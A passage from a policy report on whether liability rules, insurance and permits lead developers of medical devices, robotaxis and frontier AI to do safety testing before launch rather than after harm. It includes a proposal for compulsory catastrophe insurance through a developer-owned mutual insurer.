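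A third study by the same pair, *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), examined what happened after publicity in late 2009 about CT scanners that had given patients too much radiation. New products and patents for reducing the risk both increased for radiation equipment relative to other devices. Of the three studies, this one comes closest to providing evidence about safety work. However, customers' fear drove the work, which came after patients had been harmed.

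All three studies count inventions or products, so none shows a company moving a test from after launch to before it. They do suggest that liability for autonomous systems should fall on whoever can reduce the risk. If people hurt by a bankrupt robotaxi company could recover full damages from the firm that sold it a general-purpose chip, that firm might stop selling chips to robotaxi companies, even careful ones.

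In Britain, insurers pay other road users injured by a self-driving car, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The maker bears the cost only if the insurer recovers the money from it or raises its premiums. To do either, the insurer needs data showing whether software or a person was driving. Access to this data was still unresolved in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

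### Can insurers act as regulators?

Insurance could bring safety work forward because the company pays the premium before anyone is hurt. An insurer might refuse to cover a launch until it has seen certain tests, or charge less to a company that has run them. But insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful, since somebody else pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. In the postponement example, launching first cost 32.5 and working early cost 40. If a policy at a flat price covered the company's own expected loss of 10, launching first would cost only 22.5, excluding the premium it pays either way, and the company would have even more reason to wait. It would then need a discount of more than 17.5 for early testing to change its mind.

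Trout asks when insurers' checks outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research. At other times they have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged box-ticking. Trout concludes that insurers can add most to safety where a rare catastrophe would hit outsiders, and least where products harm their own buyers or the losses are small, because customers and courts already punish carelessness in those cases.

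That describes frontier AI better than it describes taxi collisions. Trout doesn't expect the right kind of insurance to appear there by itself, and proposes a narrow legal requirement for the major developers to insure against catastrophes. A single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by the developers it covers, would provide the policies. It would have no competitors to undercut, and its members would have a reason to monitor one another. Trout would bar pure captives, insurers that a company owns and uses to cover only itself, because they have little independence from the managers they are supposed to check.

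The proposal rests on economic theory and cases from other industries, and Trout's employer could gain from it. It also faces the problem that held up the EU's rules, because an insurer can reward good testing only if it can tell good tests from bad ones. A mutual might pay for the missing research, since its members would share the benefit, but a monopoly that chose a poor test would impose it on every major developer.

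In California, a wealthy company can deploy a driverless car without an outside insurer ever looking at its tests. The state requires the maker to show beforehand that it could pay damages, but it accepts an insurance policy, a bond or proof that the maker can insure itself.

### Which measures have changed the timing?

The evidence that rules bring safety work forward is most direct for permits. London's robotaxis still carry a driver, and after California's freeway ban Waymo resumed freeway testing with specialists at the wheel. But these are single cases with no comparison, and Waymo did its extra testing after the incidents. The medical-device studies do make comparisons, but they measure review times and patent counts, not when safety work is done. Only argument supports the claim that recalls, annual audits, the White House Accord and compulsory insurance bring safety work forward.

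California's 25,000-mile rule could provide a better test. A taxi company may open one new district in California and another in a state without such a rule in the same month. If, from April 2026, the company started finishing the same simulations earlier in California but not elsewhere, the rule would be the likely cause. To check this, researchers would need the company's dated test records, but California asks only for a description of the evidence.
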